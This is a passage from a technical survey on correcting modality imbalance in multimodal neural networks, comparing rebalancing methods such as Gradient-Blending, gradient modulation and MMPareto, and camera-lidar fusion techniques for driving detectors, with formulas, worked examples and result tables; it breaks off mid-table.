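Suppose that over a short stretch of training, loss $k$ alone would lower the held-out loss by $G_k$ and widen the gap between held-out and training loss by $O_k$. A mixture with weights $w_k$ then lowers the held-out loss by $\sum_k w_k G_k$. If the losses overfit independently, the expected square of the gap's growth is $\sum_k w_k^2 O_k^2$. The best weights minimise the squared ratio of the two:

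$$\frac{\sum_k w_k^2 O_k^2}{\big(\sum_k w_k G_k\big)^2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{G_k}{O_k^2} .$$

$Z$ makes the weights add up to one. Because $O_k$ is squared, a loss that overfits twice as much for the same gain gets a quarter of the weight. For example, if $G$ and $O$ are 0.1 and 0.4 for sound, 0.4 and 0.2 for colour video, and 0.45 and 0.3 for the joint output, the weights are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32.

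The simpler, offline version has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the training data (8 per cent on Kinetics).
2. Train each single-modality network and the joint network separately, and record $G$ and $O$ for each.
3. Compute the weights.
4. Train a new network from the start on the weighted sum of losses.

The online version recomputes the weights every few passes through the data.

For sound and colour on Kinetics, Gradient-Blending used weights of 0.014 for the sound loss, 0.630 for the colour loss and 0.356 for the joint loss. It therefore trains mostly on colour rather than making the branches equal, and the sound branch learns almost entirely through the joint loss. Accuracy rose to 74.7 per cent with the offline version and 75.8 with the online version, compared with 72.6 for colour alone. The offline version also beat the best single input for the other three combinations of sound,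 colour and optical flow.

The choice of weights matters. Equal weights gave only 70.8 per cent accuracy, slightly less than joint training with no extra losses. Learning the weights by gradient descent did not help either, because it favoured the joint output, which had the lowest training loss. The gains from Gradient-Blending also vary between datasets. On a set of sports videos, it reached 62.8 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for colour alone.

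### Slowing the branch that is ahead

Gradient modulation needs no held-out data or extra output modules. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, apply it to networks whose last layer adds up a contribution from sound and one from video. For each example, they turn each contribution into class probabilities, splitting the layer's constant term equally between the two. Let $s_a$ and $s_v$ be the probabilities that sound and video give the correct class. Summing over the current batch of examples gives a ratio of confidence:

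$$\rho_a = \frac{\sum s_a}{\sum s_v}, \qquad \rho_v = \frac{1}{\rho_a} .$$

The branch with the larger sum has a ratio above 1, and its gradient is multiplied by a damping coefficient:

$$k_u = \begin{cases} 1-\tanh(\alpha\rho_u) & \text{if } \rho_u > 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the damping. If sound gives the correct class an average probability of 0.6 and video gives it 0.3, then $\rho_a = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the coefficient for sound is $1-\tanh(1) \approx 0.24$. If one parameter in each branch has a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the video parameter moves to 0.48 as usual, but the sound parameter moves only to about 0.495.

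With the same $\alpha$, the coefficient falls from 1 to about 0.54 as soon as one branch gets slightly ahead, so two nearly equal branches could take turns being slowed.

Damping also shrinks the random variation in the gradient that comes from training on small batches, which often helps a network do well on new data. Peng and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the batch gradient. Their results on CREMA-D make it hard to credit balance with most of the improvement:

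| Training on CREMA-D | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Joint training | 51.7 |
| With gradient modulation | 59.0 |
| With added noise only | 60.2 |
| With both | 61.9 |

Noise alone, which favours neither branch, did slightly better than modulation alone. On VGG-Sound, it accounted for 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained. Comparisons of rebalancing methods should therefore include an ordinary remedy for overfitting as a control.

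Later versions change how the method measures or slows the leading branch. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds random dropping of the leading modality's features, with a probability that depends on the current gap. Adaptive gradient modulation (2023) estimates contributions with Shapley values, which also work for three modalities. The original ratio requires separate scores for each branch, and *More than Vanilla Fusion* (2023) points out that these are hard to compute when the fusion layers are nonlinear. Most camera–lidar detectors have nonlinear fusion layers.

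### Extra steps for the branch that is behind

Wu and colleagues used their greedy learner hypothesis to develop a balanced training algorithm that speeds up learning from the slower modality. In their networks, the links between the branches use both branches' features to compute *gates*, numbers that scale each branch's features up or down.

A *rebalancing step* replaces the gates on one branch with their recent average, which cuts off the other modality much as the test for the conditional utilization rate does. The branch then has to reduce its error by learning from its own input. The algorithm works as follows:

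1. Train normally for one pass through the data, adding up the size of the updates to each branch and to the fusion layers that feed its output.
2. Compute the difference between the two conditional learning speeds.
3. If it exceeds a tolerance, take a fixed number of rebalancing steps for the slower modality (five in the main experiments).
4. Take one normal step, update the totals and return to step 2.

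If the fusion layers feeding the colour output have accumulated updates of 6 and the colour branch has accumulated 2, the conditional speed of depth is $\ln(6/2) = 1.10$. If the totals are 4 for the fusion layers feeding the depth output and 5 for the depth branch, the conditional speed of colour is $\ln(4/5) = -0.22$. The difference of 1.32 is far above the tolerance of 0.1 used for gestures, so the next five steps train the colour branch.

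Wu and colleagues also tested a version that chooses between normal and rebalancing steps at random, without measuring anything. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Coloured and grey digits | Object views | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 45.3 | 90.1 | 79.8 |
| Random rebalancing | 74.1 | 91.4 | 79.9 |
| Guided rebalancing | 91.0 | 91.4 | 80.2 |

Using the measured speeds to guide the steps helped greatly on the digits, where colour was a misleading shortcut. On the object views, random steps did just as well. On gestures, the differences in accuracy were smaller than the variation between runs, but random steps left the networks better balanced, with an average difference in utilization rates of about 0.1, compared with 0.3 for guided steps.

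### A separate target for each branch

Giving each branch a loss of its own keeps it learning even after the other branch has reduced the shared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2) .$$

A disadvantage of single-modality learning is that each branch also has to learn things the other does better. In *Balance-aware Sequence Sampling Makes Multi-modal Learning Better* (2025), accuracy rose and then fell as the weight on single-modality learning increased, possibly because too much of it interferes with learning how the modalities interact.

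The losses can also pull shared parameters in opposite directions. Suppose the joint loss has the gradient $g_J = (1, 0)$ and the camera's own loss has $g_C = (-2, 1)$. Their sum is $(-1, 1)$, and a step against it would lower the camera's loss but raise the joint loss. The *Pareto method* instead looks for the shortest weighted average of the two gradients:

$$\min_{0\le a\le 1} \big\| a\,g_J + (1-a)\,g_C \big\|^2 .$$

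Here $a = 0.7$, which gives the direction $(0.1, 0.3)$. Its inner product with each gradient is 0.1, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. In 2024, Yake Wei and Di Hu proposed *MMPareto*, which applies this idea to joint and single-modality losses. Xu and colleagues describe its aim as finding a final gradient that works for every loss at once.

*Prototypical rebalancing*, a 2023 method by Fan and colleagues, measures each branch without using the fusion layer. In each branch, every class has a prototype, a feature vector that represents a typical member. A branch handles an example well if the example's features lie close to the right prototype and far from the others. If the sound features are usually much nearer their prototypes than the video features are, the method puts more weight on the loss that pulls video features towards theirs. It also holds back the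 dominant branch.

The target can also come from another network. Du and colleagues train a separate network, called a *unimodal teacher*, on each modality, and the corresponding branch of the joint network learns to imitate it. Gong and colleagues instead use the stronger branch as the teacher. They found that when a video branch had to imitate a sound branch completely, it began to misclassify clips that it had classified correctly and the sound branch had not. In their 2025 method, the weaker branch learns the correct class from the label and takes only the relative probabilities of the wrong classes from the stronger branch. The branches can swap roles from one example to the next.

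### Training branches in turn or separately

Training branches at different times prevents them from competing to reduce the same error. *MLA* (multimodal learning with alternating unimodal adaptation, 2024) updates one modality at a time. It also adjusts the gradients so that learning from one modality interferes less with what the network has learned from another, and combines the predictions with weights that vary between examples. *ReconBoost* (2024) also alternates, but trains each branch to correct the errors that the others still make.

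The order in which modalities are updated may matter. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* estimates each modality's Shapley value after every pass through the data, trains the weakest modality first, and carries over a memory of its features to the next modality. The paper proves that this order gives a lower loss than the reverse, but the proof assumes much of that conclusion by taking the stronger modality to be better at absorbing errors.

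On posts that combine an image and text, this method reached 78.4 per cent, compared with 77.5 for MLA and 76.3 for ordinary late fusion. Its text and image branches were each about 2 to 3 points less accurate than MLA's when tested alone, so more accurate branches do not always produce a more accurate fused model.

An even simpler method is to train the branches separately and then join them. Engineers can freeze the branches and train only the fusion layers, or continue training everything together. Kontras and colleagues compared these options on Something-Something, a set of 220,000 clips of hand actions, with colour video and optical flow as inputs. Ordinary joint training reached 56.3 per cent accuracy, worse than the 61.6 per cent for video alone. Starting from separately trained branches gave 64.2 per cent with the branches frozen and 61.9 per cent with further joint training, so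 the further joint training undid some of the benefit.

### Rewarding each branch for its influence

Kontras and colleagues' own method, the *multimodal competition regularizer*, splits what the two inputs reveal about the answer into four terms:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) + I(X_2;Y\mid X_1) + I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2\mid Y) .$$

The first two are what each modality adds once the other is known. The third is everything the modalities share, and the fourth removes the shared part that is irrelevant to the answer, such as a background that appears in both.

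None of these can be computed directly, so the method adds a substitute for each to the loss. For the first term, it shuffles the first modality's feature vectors among the examples in a batch and measures how far the predictions change. Call this change $D_1$, and the change from shuffling the second modality $D_2$. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run both branches, and compute the joint loss and a loss for each branch.
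2. Shuffle one modality's features at a time and rerun only the fusion layers to get $D_1$ and $D_2$.
3. Push branch 1 to raise $D_1$ and lower $D_2$, and branch 2 to do the opposite.
4. Pull together the features of examples that have the same class, and penalise features that the prediction cannot account for.

Shuffling features instead of inputs saves time because the branches run only once. The third part makes the branches compete for influence, on the reasoning that one modality's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. In one type of network, this competition raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 82.9 to 85.7 per cent, compared with training each branch to increase only its own influence. In the other type, the difference was 0.2 points.

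A large $D_1$ shows only that a modality changes the answer, not necessarily for the better, so the method still depends on the ordinary losses to keep that influence useful. On CREMA-D, the regularizer raised the accuracy of a network with pretrained branches from 73.4 to 76.2 per cent, with standard deviations of about 2 points. Part of the method's lead over plain joint training therefore comes from its other components.

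### How the methods compare

Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats earlier ones, but each paper uses its own set-up. Xu and colleagues ran 17 methods on seven datasets with the same networks and training settings. The table gives some of their results, as accuracy in per cent. CMU-MOSEI contains clips of people speaking, with text, sound and video, and the task is to judge the speakers' sentiment.

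| Method | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | CMU-MOSEI | VGG-Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single modality | 59.4 | 55.1 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 41.3 |
| Joint training | 65.5 | 65.6 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient-Blending | 71.6 | 68.8 | 85.0 | 79.6 | 51.4 |
| Gradient modulation | 67.8 | 67.0 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 48.3 |
| Prototypical rebalancing | 67.2 | 67.1 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 50.4 |
| Unimodal teachers | 67.5 | 68.6 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 51.6 |
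| MLA | 72.3 | 69.1 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| ReconBoost | 74.0 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 47.3 |
| MMPareto | 80.0 | 74.6 | 85.3 | 81.2 | 49.4 |

Nearly every method beats joint training on nearly every dataset, but the gain depends heavily on the dataset. MMPareto adds 14.5 points on CREMA-D and 1.3 on VGG-Sound. ReconBoost ranks near the top on CMU-MOSEI but falls below joint training on VGG-Sound. Gradient-Blending, the oldest method in the table, beats gradient modulation on six of the seven datasets.

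On CMU-MOSEI, text alone beats joint training, and only three of the 16 methods tested there beat text alone. A method can therefore improve on joint training without justifying the extra inputs.

MMPareto had the highest accuracy on three datasets, and no other method led on as many. Di Hu co-authored both MMPareto and the benchmark. The benchmark gives one figure per result, with no measure of variation, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though a lead of 14 points is unlikely to be.

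Methods that change the optimisation, such as gradient modulation and ReconBoost, needed about twice as much computation on average as those that change the losses.

Newer papers report further gains. *AIM* (2025), which adjusts learning within each branch's network, reports accuracy on CREMA-D 13.85 per cent above joint training but only 1.62 per cent above MLA. On UCF101, the figures are 10.09 and 2.92 per cent. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* reports a gain of 3.36 per cent over earlier methods on CREMA-D. Each paper evaluates its own method, so these results are weaker evidence than a shared benchmark would provide.

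### Whether the gains survive careful tuning

Rebalancing methods look more effective when the baseline is weak. Peng and colleagues' joint network scored 51.7 per cent on CREMA-D, and their full method raised this to 61.9. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, joint training alone reached 65.5 per cent, and gradient modulation added only 2.3 points. The two set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that a better training recipe can achieve as much as rebalancing.

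Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) tested this more directly in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results of five runs on CMU-MOSEI and the smaller CMU-MOSI, which is also labelled for sentiment. The table gives the accuracy of joint training in per cent and, below it, the change in percentage points with each alternative.

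| Training | MOSI, sound and video | MOSEI, sound and video | MOSI, text and video | MOSEI, text and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 54.9 | 32.6 | 74.4 | 44.0 |
| Gradient modulation | −1.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| The same with noise | −2.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Adaptive gradient modulation | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Prototypical rebalancing | −3.4 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
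| ReconBoost | −7.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Separate training, then joint | −3.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +1.2 |

No rebalancing method beat joint training reliably. In all four set-ups that included text (two of them with all three inputs), training the branches separately first did better than every rebalancing method. The small gains were also fragile. ReconBoost gained 0.8 points with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, but lost 0.1 points with ordinary gradient descent.

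There are good replies to part of this. Text dominates sentiment data because it carries most of the information, so there may be little imbalance to correct. The networks also received features that other software had extracted, rather than raw text, sound and video, so the branches had less to learn and training had less to neglect. Kaffeza and colleagues also left out the part of prototypical rebalancing that restrains the dominant branch.

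The gains on video are larger and do not all depend on the optimiser. With Adam, Gradient-Blending raised accuracy on Kinetics from 66.4 to 72.1 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for colour alone. Peng and colleagues' full method gained 4.9 points on CREMA-D with Adam, half its gain with ordinary gradient descent. The video results lack a separate learning-rate search for every method, including joint training.

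### Averaging separately trained networks

If competition during joint training is the problem, one could instead train single-modality networks separately and average their predictions. This is a strong alternative in Kontras and colleagues' results. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two types of network, ResNet and the larger, pretrained Conformer. "Loss and rate balancing" adds a loss for each branch and adjusts each branch's learning rate.

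| Dataset and network | Average of separate networks | Joint training | Adaptive gradient modulation | Loss and rate balancing | Competition regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, ResNet | 71.6 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| AVE, ResNet | 70.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| UCF101, ResNet | 52.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| CREMA-D, Conformer | 84.5 | 74.6 | 78.7 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| AVE, Conformer | 88.4 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 88.8 |

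Averaging outperformed joint training every time, by 4 to 10 points, and adaptive gradient modulation recovered only part of that difference. The competition regularizer always outperformed averaging, but by only 0.4 points on AVE with the stronger network and 0.2 points on Something-Something.

On CREMA-D with ResNet, joint training lost more clips than it gained. For 24.5 per cent of the test clips, the joint network was wrong although at least one single-modality network was right, compared with 12.7 per cent for the average. The joint network was right although both single-modality networks were wrong for 5.1 per cent of the test clips, compared with 2.4 per cent for the average.

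Averaging does badly when one input is much weaker than the others. On CMU-MOSI with all three inputs, Kontras and colleagues obtained 43.3 per cent from averaging, 70.7 from text alone and 73.9 from joint training. Equal weighting allowed two poor networks to outweigh a good one. In Kaffeza and colleagues' experiments, averaging also scored below joint training in five of six set-ups, although in one of those the difference was less than 0.1 points. A weighted average might do better, but choosing the weights again requires deciding how much each modality is worth.

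### Whether slowing a good branch wastes useful learning

Gradient modulation slows the more confident branch, but that branch may lead because its input is better. The confidence ratio cannot distinguish this from a lead that needs correcting. Kaffeza and colleagues built two artificial tasks to show this. In one, the fast modality was informative, and slowing it reduced test accuracy from 99.2 to 97.4 per cent. In the other, the fast modality predicted the answer perfectly in training but not in testing, so slowing it was appropriate. The method slowed it just as strongly as in the first task, but accuracy stayed at 10.1 per cent.

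A third task required both inputs, because neither alone revealed which one held the answer. Gradient modulation lowered accuracy on this task from 88 to 76 per cent. Neither branch was ahead in a useful sense, and damping the gradients seems to have disrupted what the two branches had to learn together.

Defenders of gradient modulation can answer that slowing a branch only delays its learning. On VGG-Sound, Peng and colleagues' modulated networks performed worse than ordinary ones early in training but better by the end. When the researchers tested the branches separately, both the video branch and the dominant sound branch had improved. The artificial tasks may therefore exaggerate the harm for real data, where a moderate delay gives the slower branch time to learn and the faster one still catches up.

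Other methods avoid the trade-off by helping the weaker branch and leaving the stronger one alone. Kenneth and colleagues pass the strongest modality through the fusion layers unchanged and let the weaker ones draw on it. Before fusion, the weaker branches also learn from a stronger teacher network. The method beat the best single modality by up to 8.25 per cent on data about humour and sarcasm. But helping the weaker branch is not always better than slowing the stronger one. When Kaffeza and colleagues used gradient modulation to amplify the weaker branch's gradient, the results were also close to joint training or below it.

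They argue that researchers should judge a modality by its effect on held-out accuracy, not by how fast the network fits it. Gradient-Blending already does something similar with held-out loss. But their test gives the proposal little support so far. They froze trained branches and chose one set of fusion weights for the whole dataset, either from held-out accuracy or from training loss. The two choices gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other in every set-up.

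The best weights may instead vary from one example to the next. Kaffeza and colleagues reported 79.9 per cent accuracy on CMU-MOSI with the best single set of weights and 88.6 per cent with the best weights for each clip. They chose each clip's weights knowing the correct answer, so the second figure is an upper limit that no real system could count on reaching. Some of the gap arises simply because trying several sets of weights gives several chances to be right.

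## Strengthening the camera branch in driving networks

Unlike a video classifier, a 3D detector has to locate each object in space as well as name it, and lidar is better at this than cameras are. Gradient modulation slows whichever branch is ahead, so applying it to lidar could reduce accuracy in a way that the camera cannot make up. The camera can still help with objects that lidar barely registers. In *DGFusion*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) counted the lidar points on every labelled object in the nuScenes training and validation sets. Even among objects that were at least 80 per cent visible to the cameras, over 20 per cent had one lidar point or none. Most remedies for driving networks therefore try to improve the camera branch and leave the lidar branch alone.

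### Separate losses for the camera

In MV2DFusion, nearly all real objects were matched to lidar queries, so the camera queries had little to learn from. Matching each sensor's queries to the real objects separately would give the camera queries more matches, but it may not correct the camera's poor distance estimates if the decoder still runs once on all the queries and its output is split by sensor afterwards. The decoder's self-attention layers let queries exchange information, so a camera query that starts 3 metres from a car could pick up the right position from a lidar query on the same car. Its loss would then be low despite the camera's error.

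In CCF, Wu and colleagues avoid this shortcut by training the decoder with three parallel passes that share the same weights. One pass uses the camera queries, one uses the lidar queries, and one uses both. Each pass has its own Hungarian matching and loss, and training minimises the sum of the three losses. Only the combined pass runs at inference, so the change adds no computation there.

The separation is incomplete. A camera query can't copy from a lidar query, but it can still get its position from the lidar data because queries in all three passes read the same image and lidar features.

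Fusion4CA uses a simpler method for BEVFusion, which has no separate camera queries. Luo and colleagues attach an extra detection head to the camera branch during training and remove it afterwards. The head has to find objects without lidar, so its error stays large after the fused output is accurate, and the camera branch keeps learning. The table gives mAP after six passes through the data.

| Additions to BEVFusion | mAP |
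|---|---|
| None | 64.7 |
| Camera head | 68.7 |
| Contrastive alignment | 67.0 |
| Coordinate attention | 64.6 |
| Camera head and alignment | 68.9 |
| The same, with coordinate attention | 69.3 |
| The same, with an image adapter | 69.7 |

*Contrastive alignment* pulls each camera view's image features towards the features of that view's lidar depth map and away from those of other views. Contrastive alignment and the camera head add 2.3 and 4.0 points separately but only 4.2 together, so their effects overlap heavily. Coordinate attention, which reweights the fused features by row and column, helped only once the camera features had improved. The adapter adds small trainable modules to an image network whose pretrained weights stay fixed.

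Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, not how much the network relied on each sensor, and the gains by class don't clearly show that it used the cameras better. Cameras usually help most with small objects, but compared with the fully trained BEVFusion, the final network gained only 1.0 points on bicycles and 0.8 on traffic cones, versus 1.9 on buses and 1.6 on trucks.

### A starting distance taken from lidar

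Each camera query in CCF starts at a point in space, and a poor distance estimate puts that point in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues improve the estimate with lidar. For every box that the image detector draws, they collect the lidar points that fall inside it and count them in 25 distance bins. This gives a distribution $d_L$, which they combine with the image network's own distribution $d_C$:

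$$p(k) \;\propto\; d_C(k)^{\lambda}\; d_L(k)^{1-\lambda} .$$

Here $k$ is a distance bin, and a small network outputs a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each object. The query starts at the mean of $p$.

Suppose a car is 40 metres away, and the image network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to distances of 30, 40 and 50 metres, a mean of 35 metres. If lidar gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined mean is 38.3 metres. But if most of the points in the box come from a railing in front of the car, so that lidar gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined mean is 33.9 metres, which is further from the true distance than the image estimate alone. When the box contains no points, CCF uses a uniform lidar distribution, which flattens the image estimate but leaves its most likely distance unchanged.

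This could make the camera branch depend on lidar again. The gradient that reaches the image network's distance estimate contains the factor $\lambda$, so wherever the small network gives lidar more weight, the image network learns less about distance. Removing the lidar data and comparing distance errors with and without the prior would test this, but Wu and colleagues did not do so.

With the three-pass loss already in place, the prior raised mAP in rain from 42.8 to 44.7, so it can help even when rain thins the lidar returns. This is little evidence of how well it works when lidar data is missing or wrong.

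### Withholding input during training

The most direct way to make a network learn from its cameras is *sensor dropout*, which hides the lidar data for part of training so that only the camera branch can reduce the error. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) trained a detector with one sensor's features missing in half of the training steps and both sensors' features present in the other half, and varied which sensor was dropped. The last three columns of the table give mAP.

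| Steps with cameras only | Steps with lidar only | Tested on both | Tested on lidar | Tested on cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| 0% | 50% | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

The detector reached 45.5 mAP on lidar without ever training on lidar alone, but only 3.0 on cameras without training on cameras alone. When it trained on cameras alone in one step out of eight, the camera score rose to 33.2, not far below the 36.9 of the same camera branch trained separately. The score with both sensors also rose by 3 points.

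Wang and colleagues trained UniBEV only with dropout, so the table doesn't show how dropout affects ordinary accuracy. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement lies in the camera branch, since the later layers may have learned to work without lidar features. UniBEV's fusion layer provides another measure of balance because it learns how much weight to give each sensor in each of 256 feature channels. Even with equal dropout for both sensors, 59 per cent of the total weight went to lidar.

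Dropping a whole sensor also imitates bad weather poorly, because in bad weather both sensors still work but one works worse. CCF instead hides parts of each input. It lays a grid of patches over the image, blanks some of them, and keeps only the lidar points that fall inside the blanked patches, so each part of the scene is visible to exactly one sensor. If a car lies where the lidar points are missing, a camera query is more likely to be matched to the car and learn from it. The probability of masking a training example rises gradually from 0 to 0.7.

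Wu and colleagues compared several kinds of masking. In rain, dropping whole sensors gave 42.9 mAP, masking the same patches for both sensors gave 42.8, and complementary masking gave 43.9. Gradually increasing the masking probability raised the result for complementary masking to 44.3. The methods ranked similarly at night and in Boston. Masking itself therefore did little, and the advantage came from keeping each masked patch visible to the other sensor.

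The next table gives the mAP for every combination of CCF's three parts. All the networks trained on clear daytime scenes in Singapore.

| Parts used | Singapore, clear day | Rain | Night | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 47.4 |
| Three-pass loss | 68.4 | 42.8 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| Depth prior | 68.6 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 47.5 |
| Masking | 68.4 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 49.6 |
| Loss and prior | 68.8 | 44.7 | 42.2 | 50.0 |
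| Loss and masking | 68.4 | 44.3 | 43.9 | 50.2 |
| Prior and masking | 68.7 | 44.7 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| All three | 68.2 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 50.6 |

Masking alone brought 2.6 of the 2.8 points gained in rain and 2.2 of the 3.2 gained in Boston. Without masking, the loss and the prior together did about as well in both conditions, so either approach seems to give much the same improvement. At night, the loss and the prior lowered the score unless they were combined with masking. Wu and colleagues point out that both mainly strengthen the camera branch, which is the weaker one in the dark.

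The night scores come from 15 scenes with no buses, trailers or construction vehicles, but the average still includes those three classes, so even a perfect detector could score only 70. One-point differences in these scores could easily be due to chance.

### Distillation from a camera-only network

Another way to keep the camera branch learning is to give it a target that has nothing to do with lidar. In UBD-Bench, Liu and colleagues first train a camera-only network and freeze it. While the joint network trains, both receive the same images, and an extra term in the loss penalises the difference between their camera features on the BEV grid:

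$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{MSE}\big(F_{\text{joint}},\,F_{\text{alone}}\big) .$$

MSE is the mean squared difference over all grid squares and channels. After training, Liu and colleagues discard the camera-only network. This training method is called *distillation*.

It improved the camera branch more on some tasks than on others. In detection, the branch closed about 95 per cent of the gap between its original score and that of a camera branch trained alone. It closed 86 per cent of the gap on the map grid but only 29 per cent on map lines, where its score rose from 40.42 to 43.54 mAP, compared with 51.09 for the branch trained alone.

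The complete networks gained less from the larger repair. It added only 0.62 to mean IoU on the map grid, while the partial repair added 2.52 to mAP on map lines.

A weak camera branch therefore does some harm, but less than the probe results suggest. Much of the information that the camera branch regained on the map grid was presumably already available to the network from lidar. The duplicate information might still be useful as a backup, but Liu and colleagues tested only undamaged data, where a backup is of little use.

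### Calibrating the gradients

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *FULLER*, made an early attempt to balance a driving network through its gradients. Their network is based on BEVFusion and performs detection and map segmentation at the same time. Instead of the usual confidence ratio, FULLER uses the gradients in the first fusion layer, where some weights $W_L$ read lidar features and others $W_C$ read camera features:

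$$r = \frac{\|\nabla_{W_L}\mathcal{L}\|}{\|\nabla_{W_C}\mathcal{L}\|} .$$

FULLER slows the branch with the larger gradient, using the same formula as ordinary gradient modulation. For lidar, the factor is $1-\tanh(0.1\,r)$, smoothed over successive steps. In ordinary training $r$ was 3.7, which gives a factor of about 0.65. A second mechanism balances the two tasks.

| Balancing | Ratio $r$ | Detection, mAP | Map, mean IoU |
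|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 59.1 | 44.0 |
| Sensors | 1.9 | 59.5 | 45.0 |
| Tasks | 2.8 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Both | 1.7 | 60.5 | 58.4 |

Nearly all of the 14.4-point gain on maps comes from balancing the tasks. Huang and colleagues got most of that gain without either mechanism by multiplying the weight of the map loss by ten, which raised the map score to 57.9 and left detection at 59.3.

Adding sensor balancing to task balancing raised detection by 3.4 points but lowered the map score by 1.1. When Huang and colleagues removed the images from trained networks, detection held up fairly well but map segmentation got much worse, so shifting the network towards its cameras should have helped maps more than detection.

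There are other reasons to doubt that $r$ measures balance. The gradient for each fusion weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so $r$ could be high just because lidar features have larger values. FULLER also trains with AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a steady factor of 0.65 would almost cancel out and only changes in the factor would affect training much.

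### Starting from a camera detector

In LiteFusion, Ren and colleagues add lidar data to the camera-only BEVFormer in two simple forms, a depth map seen from each camera and an overhead grid. Small modules mix these into the image features at successive stages, adding about 1 per cent to the number of parameters. The network has no separate lidar branch that could learn faster than the camera branch.

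The gain from lidar depends heavily on how the data enters the network. The small version of BEVFormer scores 36.2 mAP by itself. Adding lidar points at the input raised this by only 0.9 points, while the full set of modules raised it by 22.1. Modules in the BEV encoder, which places image features on the overhead grid, added 10.2 points alone, compared with 5.8 for those in the decoder and 4.2 for those in the image network. Lidar is most useful here for working out where things are.

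LiteFusion doesn't clearly beat sensor dropout at keeping the cameras useful. MetaBEV, which has a full lidar branch and trains with sensors missing, scores within 0.2 points of the largest LiteFusion model both with and without lidar. LiteFusion also needed a larger image network to reach those scores. Its main advantage may be that it avoids the 3D operations that run poorly on many vehicle chips.

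### A map of where to trust each sensor

The reliability map of Cao and colleagues does not improve the camera branch at all. It changes how much weight the fusion stage gives to features that already exist. For each square of the BEV grid, simple regression models predict the share of objects that a camera detector and a lidar detector would find there. They use the square's distance, its direction and the current density of lidar points. Call these predictions $S_C$ and $S_L$. A small attention layer then computes a score for each sensor $m$,

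$$s_m = w_m^{\top}F_m + \lambda \log S_m ,$$

where $F_m$ is the sensor's feature vector, and $w_m$ and $\lambda$ come from training. A softmax turns the two scores into weights that add up to one. If the feature terms are equal, $S_C = 0.3$, $S_L = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$, the camera gets a weight of one third. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gets 0.41.

Cao and colleagues freeze the branches and tune less than 4 per cent of the detector's parameters, which takes two to three GPU-hours. The gains were 1.3 mAP for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion, 0.4 for FUTR3D and 0.1 for GAFusion. FUTR3D and GAFusion already adapt their fusion to the scene, and GAFusion's gain was not statistically significant.

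Tests on BEVFusion separate the effect of the map from that of the extra training. The attention layer without the map added 0.3 points, and a random map lowered the score by 0.2. A map based only on distance and direction added 0.2, and including point density raised the gain to 0.6. The full version, with a separate model for each distance zone, added 1.1.

Greater use of the camera may explain little of these gains. On average, the lidar detector found more objects than the camera detector in every distance zone, so the map could just as well increase the network's reliance on lidar in much of the grid. Cao and colleagues did not measure reliance before and after.

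The map also doesn't directly account for weather or lighting. Sparse returns in rain would change its point-density input, but a dark image or a dirty lens would not affect it. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, instead compute a confidence score for each sensor from its current features. They train the scoring module on pairs of intact and corrupted inputs. Their detector reached 70.6 mAP on the uncorrupted nuScenes test set, against 70.4 for CMT, but it also combines information over time, so the confidence scores may not explain the improvement.

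### Clean data, bad weather and missing lidar

The papers test these methods in very different ways. The table lists the mAP change under each condition, and a dash means the method's own paper gives no such comparison. The full nuScenes validation set includes rain and night scenes, but only Wu and colleagues score them separately.

| Method | Clean or mixed data | Rain and night | Lidar removed | Measure of balance |
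|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | 68.4 to 68.2 | 41.9 to 44.7; 42.9 to 44.2 | – | Separate scores for camera and lidar queries |
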